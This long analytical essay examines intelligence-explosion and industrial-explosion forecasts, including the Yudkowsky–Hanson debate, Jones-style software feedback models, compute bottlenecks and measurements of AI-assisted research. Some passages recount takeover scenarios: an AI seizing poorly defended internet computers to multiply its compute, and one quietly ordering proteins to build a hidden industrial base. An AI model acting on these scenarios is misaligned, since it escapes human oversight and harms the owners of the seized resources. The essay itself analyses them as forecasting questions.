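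Ord doubts that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some feedback loops in AI can take seconds, such as an AI system rewriting the software around its own model. Improving a model's initial training takes months, and replacing extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method that prints the finest patterns on chips, could take decades. He expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements soon unless the slower ones also progress, and he expects each slower loop to have some minimum length.

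If so, and if each round improves capability by a constant percentage, he expects an explosion to have four phases:

- **Human speed.** People do the research, and capability grows exponentially.
- **Acceleration.** AI systems take over more of the work and rounds get shorter. The growth rate rises, so growth is faster than exponential.
- **Machine speed.** Generation time reaches its minimum. Growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate.
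- **Plateau.** Capability approaches a ceiling and growth slows down, which completes an S-shaped curve.

Suppose each round improves capability by 20 per cent, and rounds shrink from twelve months to one. Growth then rises from 20 per cent a year to almost ninefold a year, and stays at that rate until capability nears its ceiling. If each round instead added a fixed amount, capability would grow linearly during the machine-speed phase. The ceiling might also be well below the limits of intelligence itself, for example if neural networks or silicon chips can be improved only so far, or if the system lacks the data to learn certain skills.

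A curve fitted during any one of these phases would mislead a forecaster about the next. A curve fitted to the human-speed phase would miss the acceleration, and a hyperbola fitted to the acceleration would predict a singularity that the minimum generation time prevents. Ord can explain why the curve would bend but not when, because nobody has measured the minimum generation time or the ceiling. He suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report their current generation times, especially for the main stages of training. The speed of the third phase could matter more than its shape, since even a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of human-paced progress every year.

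## Factories and molecular manufacturing

If factories can't speed up, each round of using faster chips to develop still faster ones includes a fixed delay. The most ambitious proposal for removing that delay is molecular manufacturing, which would build products, including copies of its own machinery, by placing molecules precisely. Yudkowsky and Hanson debated in 2008 how it would affect the world economy. More recent forecasts start with robots that build robots in fairly ordinary factories. This approach would be slower but would need much less new science.

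### Drexler's proposal

The engineer Eric Drexler introduced molecular manufacturing to a wide audience in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked out the engineering in *Nanosystems* (1992). Ordinary chemistry mixes molecules in bulk and relies on random collisions to bring the right ones together. Drexler proposed tiny machines that would hold a reactive molecule against a chosen spot on a workpiece, so that it bonds only there. Larger machines would join the resulting parts into bigger ones, up to products that people can handle. The machines would themselves be made of such parts, so one set could build another.

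Small machines should also work fast. If a machine shrinks to a tenth of its length and its parts move at the same speed, they have a tenth as far to travel, so it performs ten times as many operations a second. Each operation handles a thousandth as much material, but the machine's mass also falls to a thousandth, so it processes its own mass in a tenth of the time.

The Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley published the best-known objections to molecular manufacturing in 2001 and debated them with Drexler in open letters in 2003. Smalley argued that a chemical reaction involves many atoms at once, and that there isn't room for enough mechanical fingers to control them all. He also argued that the fingers would stick to the atoms they were moving. Drexler answered that he had never proposed a finger for each atom, and that enzymes and ribosomes (the parts of a cell that make proteins) build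 precise structures without fingers. Smalley replied that enzymes need water and can't make materials such as steel or silicon crystals.

The dispute is still open, since nobody has built a general-purpose molecular factory or shown that one is impossible. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which calls the technology atomically precise manufacturing, argues that some form of it must be possible because cells already use one, and suggests synthetic biology as a route. This is a good argument for machines made of proteins, but it doesn't show whether machines could work with harder materials at the speeds Drexler calculated.

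### The 2008 exchange

In "Total Nano Domination", a post in Hanson and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky asks why no company or country used computers to take over the world. He answers that nobody controlled the whole supply chain. Engelbart's laboratory had to buy its chips and electricity, so it couldn't improve them itself. A molecular factory could use atoms from its surroundings as perfectly machined spare parts and build its own solar cells. Its owners could then keep improving it without trading with anyone.

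Such a factory might also spread very quickly. Yudkowsky cites a calculation by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas that some self-copying robots could cover the Earth in two days. But he doubts that a one-week lead in a race between a hundred groups to build them would be enough for world domination, because the winners would still have to design and debug weapons or surveillance systems for their robots to build. He also criticises *Nanosystems* for assuming that every failed component fails visibly, immediately and without side effects.

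A factory can also be partly self-copying. It might make 99 per cent of itself and still need an expensive computer chip from outside. The same supply of outside parts would then support a hundred times as many factories, but after this one-off gain, their number could grow only as fast as the supply of chips. Yudkowsky therefore accepted that many countries might approach full self-copying together, with none gaining a sudden military advantage.

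Yudkowsky worried more about such factories combined with fast minds. Suppose one country gets emulated researchers working a day before its rivals, and molecular computers run them at 10,000 times human speed. They experience about a year in the first hour and use it to reach 100,000 times human speed. In the next hour they experience more than ten years and reach a million times. Yudkowsky used this scenario to argue that races become less stable as more of the supply chain comes under one owner's control, though he didn't expect events to unfold exactly this way. Today, a laboratory battery that is 50 per cent better is only a news item, because somebody has to build a factory before anyone can use it. If armies could rebuild all their equipment in minutes, the same discovery could cause a military crisis.

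Hanson replied the same day with extracts from his 1999 essay "Dreams of Autarky". He thought futurists overestimate how self-sufficient future groups will be, perhaps because humans evolved in small tribes that made nearly everything they needed. For example, many people imagine self-sufficient colonies in space, but hardly anyone wants one in Antarctica, where it would be easier to build. Drexler's factory would need quality control, waste management and error recovery in a single device, which Hanson thought would take far more advanced AI than anyone had. Small isolated groups become more capable over time, but small groups that trade also improve and stay far ahead.

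Hanson's later post "Whither Manufacturing?" explains why large plants often produce at a lower cost per unit. When a plant processes bulk materials, its output tends to rise with its volume but its cost with its surface area. A plant that is twice as long, wide and high processes eight times as much for about four times the cost, so each unit costs about half as much. Small local plants, however, save on transport and can offer more variety. The balance can shift either way, so Hanson saw no general trend towards local production. Even fully automated plants might specialise and ship parts to one another.

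Yudkowsky pointed out that a typical computer does its own hard calculations, although sending them to a specialised machine elsewhere would cost very little. This example is less convincing now, because people send much of their AI work to huge data centres. But Hanson's point that the factory would need advanced AI is weak against Yudkowsky, who expected the AI to come first and design the factory.

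Their sharpest disagreement was about what such an AI would need to know. Hanson said that if manufacturing stays spread out, an AI would find it harder to build equipment unnoticed. Yudkowsky answered that it could order a few proteins by post, since ribosomes are already molecular factories that can copy themselves. Hanson thought this assumed extreme intelligence, because a week-old AI that had done nothing visible except order proteins would have to know how to turn them into an industry more powerful than the rest of the world's. Yudkowsky's own complaint about debugging supports Hanson, because the AI would have to get new molecular machines right with very few tests.

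### Fast minds and slow construction

An AI could improve itself quickly without changing the physical world quickly. Yudkowsky's post "Hard Takeoff" describes how this might happen without nanotechnology. An AI running on a thousand processors calculates that its planned improvements will take fifty years. It then gets 10,000 times as much computing power by taking over poorly defended computers on the internet or renting computers legally. If this makes it improve itself only ten times as fast, the planned improvements take five years instead of fifty, and all its later improvements also benefit from the extra computers.

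This scenario requires no manufacturing, because the computers already exist. Yudkowsky also suspected that better algorithms could get much faster thinking out of existing chips, which perform billions of steps a second, while neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second. He refused to put dates on any of this, and the post gives no timetable for building physical things.

Yudkowsky's story about emulated researchers needs nanotechnology, mainly for the computers. Hanson asked whether it assumed an economy that could double in much less than a day. Yudkowsky replied that it didn't depend on the rate of production, because about a cubic metre of molecular computers might be enough. He also agreed that if the first emulations ran at a hundredth of human speed on ordinary chips, they would give their owners no special advantage.

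Whether a rapid physical transformation needs nanotechnology depends on the timescale. To rebuild the world's industry in days, an AI would need molecular manufacturing or some engineered form of life, because no ordinary factory can copy itself that fast. Over several years, capable robots and ordinary factories might be enough.

### Three feedback loops

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, make a similar separation within AI development itself. They describe three loops through which AI could speed up its own progress:

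- **Software.** AI systems write better algorithms, which make the next AI systems more capable. The delay is the time it takes to train a new model, currently a matter of months.
- **Chip technology.** AI systems design better chips. The delay is longer than for software but shorter than for chip production.
- **Chip production.** AI systems and robots build more chip factories. This loop has the longest delay, since a new factory usually takes years.

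According to *Three types of intelligence explosion*, AI will probably automate the software loop first and chip production last. Even if better software alone isn't enough for an explosion, progress might accelerate once better chips add to the gains, or once AI systems also automate the factories. The explosion would then depend on slower physical processes.

Davidson and colleagues expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one country or company, and an explosion that needs all three loops to spread it over many countries and industries. So in the 2008 argument, Yudkowsky's view that a single AI could outrun everyone else is most plausible if software is enough, while Hanson's view that production would stay spread over many trading groups is most plausible if the other loops are needed too.

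### Robots that build robots

In an industrial explosion, the physical counterpart of an intelligence explosion, factories staffed by robots build more robots and more factories. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect it to start later and go more slowly. A company can run millions of copies of an AI system as soon as it has trained one, but it would need years to build millions of robots. They describe three stages, in what they call a rough research note.

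In the first stage, AI systems direct human workers, perhaps by watching through cameras and giving each worker advice. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that better workers would double physical output, better-run firms would triple it, and office workers moving to manual jobs would double it again. They round the total to a tenfold gain. In the second stage, robots replace the workers. The third stage is nanotechnology.

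They estimate the initial pace of the second stage in two ways. US manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of plant and equipment (the note misprints both figures as billions). If all that value were new plant and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Running factories day and night under AI management might cut the doubling time to a year or less.

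The other estimate starts from a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. But the robot's price includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it. If the factory's owner normally spreads that cost over ten years and now has to recover it in one, that part of the price becomes ten times as large. After adjusting for this and for the cost of building factories quickly, Davidson and Hadshar again arrive at about a year. They are less confident about the real world, and conclude that early doublings there would probably take "on the order of a few years".

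Manufacturing output is an awkward measure for this purpose because it includes goods such as breakfast cereal and medicines, which can't become machine tools. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) avoids this problem by using the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The economist Wassily Leontief developed such tables in the 1930s. John von Neumann later showed how to find the fastest rate at which an economy can grow when it makes all its own inputs. Growth is fastest with a mix of industries in which every necessary stock, from steel to power stations, grows at the same rate.

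Binder finds that if robots replaced workers and production methods stayed as they were in 2017, output could double about once a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays. Making the robots and chips ten times as expensive barely changes the result, because they are a small part of total output. Today's economy grows much more slowly because it consumes about four-fifths of its output and would have no workers for extra factories if it built them. If the automated economy reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months.

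The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because both depend on how much US industry produces with a given amount of equipment. But Binder's calculation shows that fast growth doesn't require self-sufficient factories. His 402 industries trade with one another, and only the whole economy has to reproduce itself. So even if Hanson is right that production will stay spread out, the economy could still grow many times faster than it does now.

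Building a second factory also doubles output without any new discoveries, whereas a software loop needs a steady supply of them because copying a program adds no new algorithms. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast from their research organisation, Forethought, Davidson and MacAskill argue that the case for recursive self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software.

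### From a year to a few days

Davidson and Hadshar expect later doublings to be much faster. They use experience curves, which relate the cost of a product to the amount produced so far. Based on figures from other industries, they assume that the cost of a robot halves after the number of robots doubles between one and five times. When the cost halves, the same effort builds twice as many robots, so the doubling time halves too.

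By one estimate, 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 100 trillion humanoid robots, about a billion times as many as companies have built so far. The number of robots could therefore double about thirty times. If costs halve every five doublings, the doubling time falls from a year to about six days over nearly ten years. If costs halve every three doublings, it falls to about nine hours within six years.

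This extends experience curves a very long way. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that solar panels, which have one of the best records, have fallen in price more than 200-fold since 1976 while capacity grew more than 100,000-fold. Prices therefore halved with roughly every two doublings of capacity, but over only about 17 doublings. The result also depends on the starting point, because robots need mines, power stations and factories, which have already been through many doublings. If the count starts at eight billion robots, about one for each person, fewer than fourteen doublings remain, and the doubling time falls only to between two and eight weeks. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that growth could be slower if other equipment doesn't get cheaper as quickly as robots.

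Davidson and Hadshar use animals to check whether such speeds are physically possible. Some bacteria double in hours, but they doubt that anything so simple could build a modern economy, so they look at animals with brains. In good conditions, a population of fruit flies can double in about a day and a population of rats in about six weeks. These examples show that matter can organise itself into complicated moving things at that pace, but not that steel machines can do it or that anyone could direct animals to do industrial work. The animals also start with food that other organisms have made. For this reason, a reader commenting on *The Industrial Explosion* proposes engineered animals, which could multiply without a worldwide supply chain and then build conventional factories. No one has made such animals.

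### Materials, energy and tasks left over

Binder notes that mining makes up only about 1 per cent of output, so even a large rise in its costs would do little to slow growth. But he expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold. An economy that also gave up other fossil fuels could switch to solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants, with a doubling time closer to two years than one.

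Energy sets a firmer but distant limit. People use energy equal to about 0.01 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that solar panels on less than 2 per cent of the world's oceans or deserts could supply a hundred times as much. But power stations take time to build. In Binder's model of a realistic build-out, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again, and total economic output takes several years to double for the first time.

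Some tasks might also resist automation. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, they could move to that task from all the others, and production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. He expects AI developers to have automated the remaining tasks by then. This is reasonable if output doubles every year, because twentyfold growth would take more than four years, but if output doubled every month, developers would have just over four months.

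All these estimates assume that AI systems can already do the necessary physical work, and so far they can't. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, and Binder's examples of what robots could do in 2026 include folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), objected that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is. That seems right about the calculations. Binder's view of the likelihood relies on a separate argument that countries which restrict robots would fall behind those that don't, and that argument can't be tested with the input-output tables.

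### A one-month doubling in two kinds of factory

Hanson's forecast included the possibility that the world economy would double in a month instead of about fifteen years. A simple model shows what this would require of factories. In it, all output goes into new plants, nothing wears out, and builders spread their work evenly over the time a plant takes to finish. If a plant takes a year to build, the plants that open over the next year are those now under construction. So the stock of plants grows each year by as much as existing plants can build in a year.

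US manufacturers produce value equal to 48 per cent of their plant and equipment each year. If all of that output went into new plant and equipment, the stock would grow 1.48-fold a year and double in 21 months. The table shows how growth would change if factories became more productive, or if they could copy themselves in a month.

| Type of factory | Time to build a new one | Productivity (today = 1) | Doubling time |
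|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12 months | 1 | 21 months |
| Ordinary | 12 months | 4 | 8 months |
| Ordinary | 12 months | 100 | 2 months |
| Ordinary | 12 months | 8,500 | 1 month |
| Self-copying | 1 month | 25 | 1 month |

Doubling every month means growing 4,096-fold in a year. Ordinary factories would therefore need 4,095 times their own number under construction at any moment, which is why their productivity has to rise so much. Self-copying factories need to build only one copy each per month. That still requires 25 times today's productivity, but fruit fly populations grow faster.

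Even self-copying factories couldn't double world product every month for long. If energy use rose in step with output, after thirteen months the economy would need about 80 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Monthly doubling could continue after that only if each dollar of output needed less and less energy, or if the factories spread into space.

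## The software feedback model

Robot factories would take years to multiply, but a company can copy better software onto chips it already owns. Many recent forecasts therefore focus on whether software alone could keep AI progress accelerating with a fixed stock of chips. Tom Davidson published an early formal model of AI takeoff in 2023, and several later models start from an equation Charles Jones published in 1995.

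### From human researchers to AI researchers

Jones's equation is

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

In the AI version, A is the efficiency of AI software, L is the amount of research labour, and δ sets how productive each researcher is. When A doubles, a developer can train an equally capable system with half the compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

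The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. At λ = 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly good ideas get harder to find. At β = 0.5, each doubling of efficiency takes 1.4 times as much research as the one before. With a constant number of researchers, progress would therefore slow down.

AI researchers change this because better software makes them cheaper to run. If a fixed quantity of compute K runs all the researchers, their number is

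L = KA

and Jones's equation becomes

dA/dt = δK^λ A^(1+λ−β)

The software feedback model is the growth equation dA/dt = kA^p with p = 1 + λ − β. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the AI workforce, which makes research 2^λ times as fast, but the next doubling takes 2^β times as much research. Growth accelerates if r = λ/β exceeds 1.

The ratio r is also the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. The chip-making figures for 1971 to 2014 give an r of about 5, since transistor numbers doubled 21 times while research effort doubled just over four times.

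The step L = KA assumes that research which reduces the compute needed to train AI systems also reduces the compute needed to run them, by the same factor. Cunningham and colleagues model the two kinds of efficiency separately in an appendix. The step also increases the number of researchers but not their intelligence, so Ord describes the result as a "labour explosion" and not really a model of an intelligence explosion. He considers it something like a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent and presumably would whenever that was more productive.

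### Ten doublings on the same chips

Suppose λ is 0.6 and the first doubling of software efficiency takes three months. Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as efficient. The table shows how long they take, in months, for four values of β.

| β | r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | First ten | All, without end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 14 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 22 | 45 |
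| 0.6 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 30 | infinite |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 3.3 | 7.6 | 50 | infinite |

With an r of 1.2, the thousandfold gain takes less than half as long as with an r of 0.8. But after two doublings the two cases are only about two weeks apart, so early data from the loop itself would hardly distinguish them.

Knowing r isn't enough to work out a timetable either, because the threshold depends on the ratio of λ to β but the pace depends on their difference. With λ = 0.2 and β = 0.1, r is 2, as in the first row, but the ten doublings take 22 months instead of 14.

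### Estimating r from the past

AI systems have not yet done all the research themselves, so forecasters infer r from years in which people did it. If software efficiency grows at a steady rate, the extra research each year must exactly offset the growing difficulty. In that case, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill (2025) measured research input in two ways. As in earlier work, they first counted published papers. They did this for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. Their central estimates of r were above 1 in all three fields and highest for language models, but the ranges were wide enough that r could plausibly be below 1.

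Their other measure combined staff and compute at OpenAI from late 2022. Compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. Compute made up roughly two-thirds of research spending, so they gave it two-thirds of the weight. By this measure, total research input grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency grew about threefold a year, which gives an r of about 0.96.

Ho and Whitfill acknowledge weaknesses in both measures. Counting papers on language models leaves out ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, a design feature that owed a lot to computer vision. Counting OpenAI's staff leaves out academics whose work OpenAI used. Academic research probably grew more slowly than OpenAI did, so including it would lower the estimated growth of research input and raise r. The efficiency figure is only an average over several years, and the arrival of reasoning models, which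 work through a problem at length before answering, may have sped up efficiency gains.

Other forecasters use different values. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses a median of 1.2. According to *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the central estimates in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a September 2026 working paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. A λ above 1 is odd in Jones's terms, because duplicated work should keep it below 1. It would make sense if better software produced smarter AI researchers as well as more of them.

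| Estimate | What counts as research input | r |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill, three fields | Published papers | Above 1, very uncertain |
| Ho and Whitfill, OpenAI | Staff and compute | 0.96 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Staff and compute | 1.0 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Researchers' thinking | 1.2 |
| Chan and colleagues | Effective research labour | 1.39 |

These figures are close, but they don't all measure the same thing. An r based on staff and compute applies when both grow. In a software explosion only the AI workforce grows, so that r needs a further adjustment before it can be compared with 1.

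Another problem is that Jones wrote the equation for whole economies, where the number of researchers rises by a few per cent a year. But a software explosion would multiply the research workforce by orders of magnitude within a few years. Nothing in the equation limits how many researchers can usefully work at once, so it implies that enough of them could make any amount of progress in five minutes, even though real researchers would still have to wait for their experiments to finish.

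Like Solomonoff's model of computer prices, the software model describes a process but takes its most important number from a past trend. A critic of trend lines who trusts an r of 1.2 is still extrapolating, but from a past value of r instead of a growth curve. This may be an improvement, because r might change less than the growth rate when conditions change, but nobody has shown that it does.

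### An eightfold jump at the start

Davidson and Houlden's forecast begins when AI systems can take over AI research. They estimate that software progress would immediately become 2 to 32 times as fast as it was in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. They base this estimate on surveys of AI researchers, a list of specific things that automated researchers could do, and a simple formula for research output. From then on, r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down.

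In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, compute stays constant and the AI workforce grows in proportion to software efficiency. They assume that software can improve by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before it reaches its limits, and they gradually lower r towards zero as it approaches them. They conclude that a software explosion would more likely than not compress three years of AI progress into one, but they give only about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten years into one.

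The three-year result depends heavily on the initial jump. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to growing compute. With compute now constant, an eightfold rise in the pace of software progress makes overall progress four times as fast, which is enough to produce the three-year result if that pace lasts for most of a year. For example, if software efficiency had been tripling every year, with λ at 0.6 and r at 0.9, progress would slow with every doubling, but three years' worth would still take only about eleven months. Anyone asking whether AI progress will speed up enormously should therefore examine the factor of 8 closely, since it comes largely from asking people to imagine working with colleagues they have never had.

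### Experiments need chips

The main objection to an intelligence explosion driven by software alone is that AI research needs chips as well as thinking, because researchers test ideas by training models. If a laboratory gets a million AI researchers but no extra chips, most of them may spend their time waiting to run experiments.

Ho and Whitfill show how much fixed compute could matter. In the simplest formula, called Cobb-Douglas, research output depends on compute raised to one power and labour raised to another, and the two powers add up to 1. If compute's power is two-thirds and compute stays fixed, doubling the AI workforce raises research output by only 26 per cent. The effective r falls to a third of its measured value, which puts all of their estimates below 1 and lowers the OpenAI figure from 0.96 to 0.32.

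Even this formula lets labour make up for missing compute without limit. A harsher version uses the CES formula, with which Hanson combined his growth modes. With equal weights, research output is

F = ((K^ρ + L^ρ)/2)^(1/ρ)

When the power ρ is negative, each input limits what the other can achieve. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* calculates that with ρ = −0.2, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by a factor of only about 30. The next table gives the maximum speed-up and the implied elasticity of substitution for other values of ρ.

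| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1.00 | no limit |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4 |
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 |

A small change in an elasticity that nobody has measured well is enough to reduce the speed-up from thousandfold to fourfold. Any ceiling would rule out a singularity, because the research input would stop growing while ideas kept getting harder to find. A ceiling of 32 would still allow a few years of extraordinarily fast progress.

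Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity in 2025, using changes in the price of compute relative to the price of researchers. They found that labour can substitute for compute quite easily if they count all research compute, but not if they count experiments close in size to the largest current models. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

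Defenders of a software explosion reply that good researchers need fewer experiments because they design them more carefully and run fewer useless ones. They also note that the ratio of compute to researchers has changed by orders of magnitude. If a negative ρ applied strictly, a shortage of one of the two inputs should have stopped progress by now, and that hasn't happened. This seems a strong reply to the simple formula. It is weaker if the scarce input is experiments near the size of the best models, because those models have grown along with the supply of chips, so the number of such experiments a laboratory can run has changed much less.

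The key question is therefore how large the experiments that matter are, and a laboratory could investigate it. Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. They also want to know how often an improvement found in small training runs carries over to large ones. If most improvements do, researchers can explore with small models and need far less compute. But testing this at the largest scale takes a training run of that size, which only a few companies can afford.

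### Improvements that work only at scale

Compute could also hold back software because some of the best algorithmic ideas of recent years mainly help developers with a great deal of compute. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) estimate that better algorithms made the initial training of models about 2.5 times as efficient each year at the largest scales, but only 1.5 times at small scales. This is evidence against researchers' usual assumption that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect on capability as doubling training compute.

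Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with a deliberately extreme formula, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either compute or algorithmic quality, whichever is smaller. If compute is 100, raising algorithmic quality from 10 to 100 lifts capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising it further, to 1,000, adds nothing, so AI researchers who find better algorithms can't increase capability again until the developer gets more chips.

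They also reply to their own example. Companies have been expanding compute quickly, so their researchers had good reason to look for algorithms that suit very large training runs. A workforce with a fixed stock of chips would look for different ones, as academic laboratories on small budgets already do to some extent. If so, Gundlach's finding reflects what researchers were looking for more than what they could have found. Past data can't settle this, because compute grew throughout the period.

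### Software and hardware together

Holding compute fixed makes the mathematics simple, but real companies buy more chips when their products improve. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several research sectors in which progress in one helps the others. Better software helps chip designers, and better chips help the people and programs that write software. There is also feedback through the economy, because higher output pays for more research.

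Sectors that are each too weak to accelerate alone can accelerate together. A hypothetical example has two sectors, with strengths given as the percentage by which each kind of research speeds up.

| Improvement | Software research | Hardware research |
|---|---|---|
| Software gets 1% better | 0.80% | 0.25% |
| Hardware gets 1% better | 0.25% | 0.80% |
| Both get 1% better | 1.05% | 1.05% |

If only software improved, a 1 per cent gain would make software research 0.8 per cent faster, so the growth rate would fall. When both improve, research speeds up by a larger percentage than the technology it builds on, so the growth rate rises. The same test extends to more sectors with unequal links, where growth accelerates if the dominant eigenvalue of the matrix of links exceeds 1.

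In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assume that software research is fully automated but only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors is. The simulation reaches a singularity within six years. They also find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth, provided automation of the remaining tasks advances fast enough.

Six years is much slower than the 14 or 22 months in the earlier example, though this result no longer requires r to exceed 1 for software alone. Compute bottlenecks are a weaker objection to this model because compute also improves in it. But the model has more links to estimate, and the link between chip design and software research is no easier to observe than r. The six years also begin once software research is fully automated, rather than today.

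Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at roughly 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. The slower loops have higher odds, which fits the earlier finding that building a second factory requires no new discovery. These judgements rest on qualitative arguments, and a slow loop that accelerates may still matter less in the first few years than a fast one that fails to keep accelerating.

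Cunningham and colleagues note that the economic loop already runs inside single companies, whose revenue has roughly tripled each year and helps pay for chips. But investors still provide most of the money, so the loop depends on what they expect from AI as well as on what AI earns. It also needs places to put the chips, and local opposition ended at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

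### Is the loop strong enough yet?

AI systems already do part of the research, so researchers should be able to measure the strength of the feedback loop before full automation. Cunningham and colleagues attempted this in September 2026. They asked whether AI progress would keep speeding up without growth in staff, compute or any other outside input, which they called a self-sustaining acceleration.

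Their test multiplies three quantities:

- **Returns to research.** This is r for staff and compute together. They assume that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so the ratio is 1.
- **Capability from efficiency.** They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points.
- **Research from capability.** This is the extra research effort a company gets from a model that scores one point higher.

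The loop sustains itself if the product exceeds 1. Given the first two values, the product reaches 1 when each extra point on the index raises research effort by about 15 per cent. At that threshold, a doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points, which together double research effort, and the doubled effort is enough to offset the greater difficulty of the next doubling.

The last quantity is a rough estimate based on almost no evidence. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent. At that time, studies hadn't clearly shown any gain for engineers who used AI. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its own staff estimated their gain at about fourfold. Spread over 16 points, this comes to 9 per cent per point, well short of the 15 per cent needed. On these figures, a doubling of efficiency yields only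 about 48 per cent more research. Reaching the threshold would have taken a gain of nearly twelvefold.

The fourfold figure is a self-assessment by Anthropic's staff, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, surveyed technical workers and got self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Spread over the same 16 points, those gains come to only 2 to 4 per cent per point. Faster engineering also doesn't necessarily mean more research, since research needs compute too.

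But the threshold is as uncertain as the measurement, because it depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and published estimates of that rate differ a lot. The table varies only that rate.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | r | Threshold per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (initial training, largest scale) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold (the value they chose) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of development) | 1.1 | 13% |
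| 10-fold (all stages, higher estimate) | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, which Anson Ho published in February 2026, the same 9 per cent would be enough. However, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore have been growing much faster than threefold, which would lower r and raise the threshold.

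Using an average over 16 points is also a problem because the gain per point has almost certainly risen, as Cunningham and colleagues say. GPT-5 helped researchers far more than GPT-4 had, while no improvement among the earliest language models would have helped them at all. Suppose the gain per point started at zero and rose in a straight line, averaging 9 per cent. The latest point would then be worth about 17 per cent, which is above the threshold. So the calculation is decent evidence that the loop did not sustain itself over the whole period since early 2025, but much weaker evidence about the past few months. Repeated measurements of how much research a company gains when it moves from one model to the next would help most.

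### What the companies and researchers report

Nearly all the direct evidence comes from the companies that sell the systems. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also compared Claude with human researchers at choosing the next step in AI research. Claude models from 2025 won half the comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026. Li and colleagues recount that OpenAI measured 3.1 days of coding-agent work per human working day in its research organisation in mid-August. They point out that this figure counts running time rather than effective research, and that growing compute accounts for some of the acceleration.

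Lines of code have the same weakness. An engineer with a coding agent may write eight times as much code and discover little more, and a laboratory that merges more code may just be writing longer programs. Winning 64 per cent of research decisions is closer to the input the model requires, though those decisions still have to go through experiments before they improve the software.

METR has tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a small but real research problem in which volunteers compete to train a small language model in the shortest time. Tom Cunningham and colleagues report that improvements by human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of speed. Agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but spending more than a few thousand dollars on a run brought almost no further gain. Cunningham and Manish Shetty compare the agents to apple pickers who quickly take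 the low fruit and can't reach the rest. The curve for agents comes from a single run, so a better agent or a luckier run might have achieved a larger speedup.

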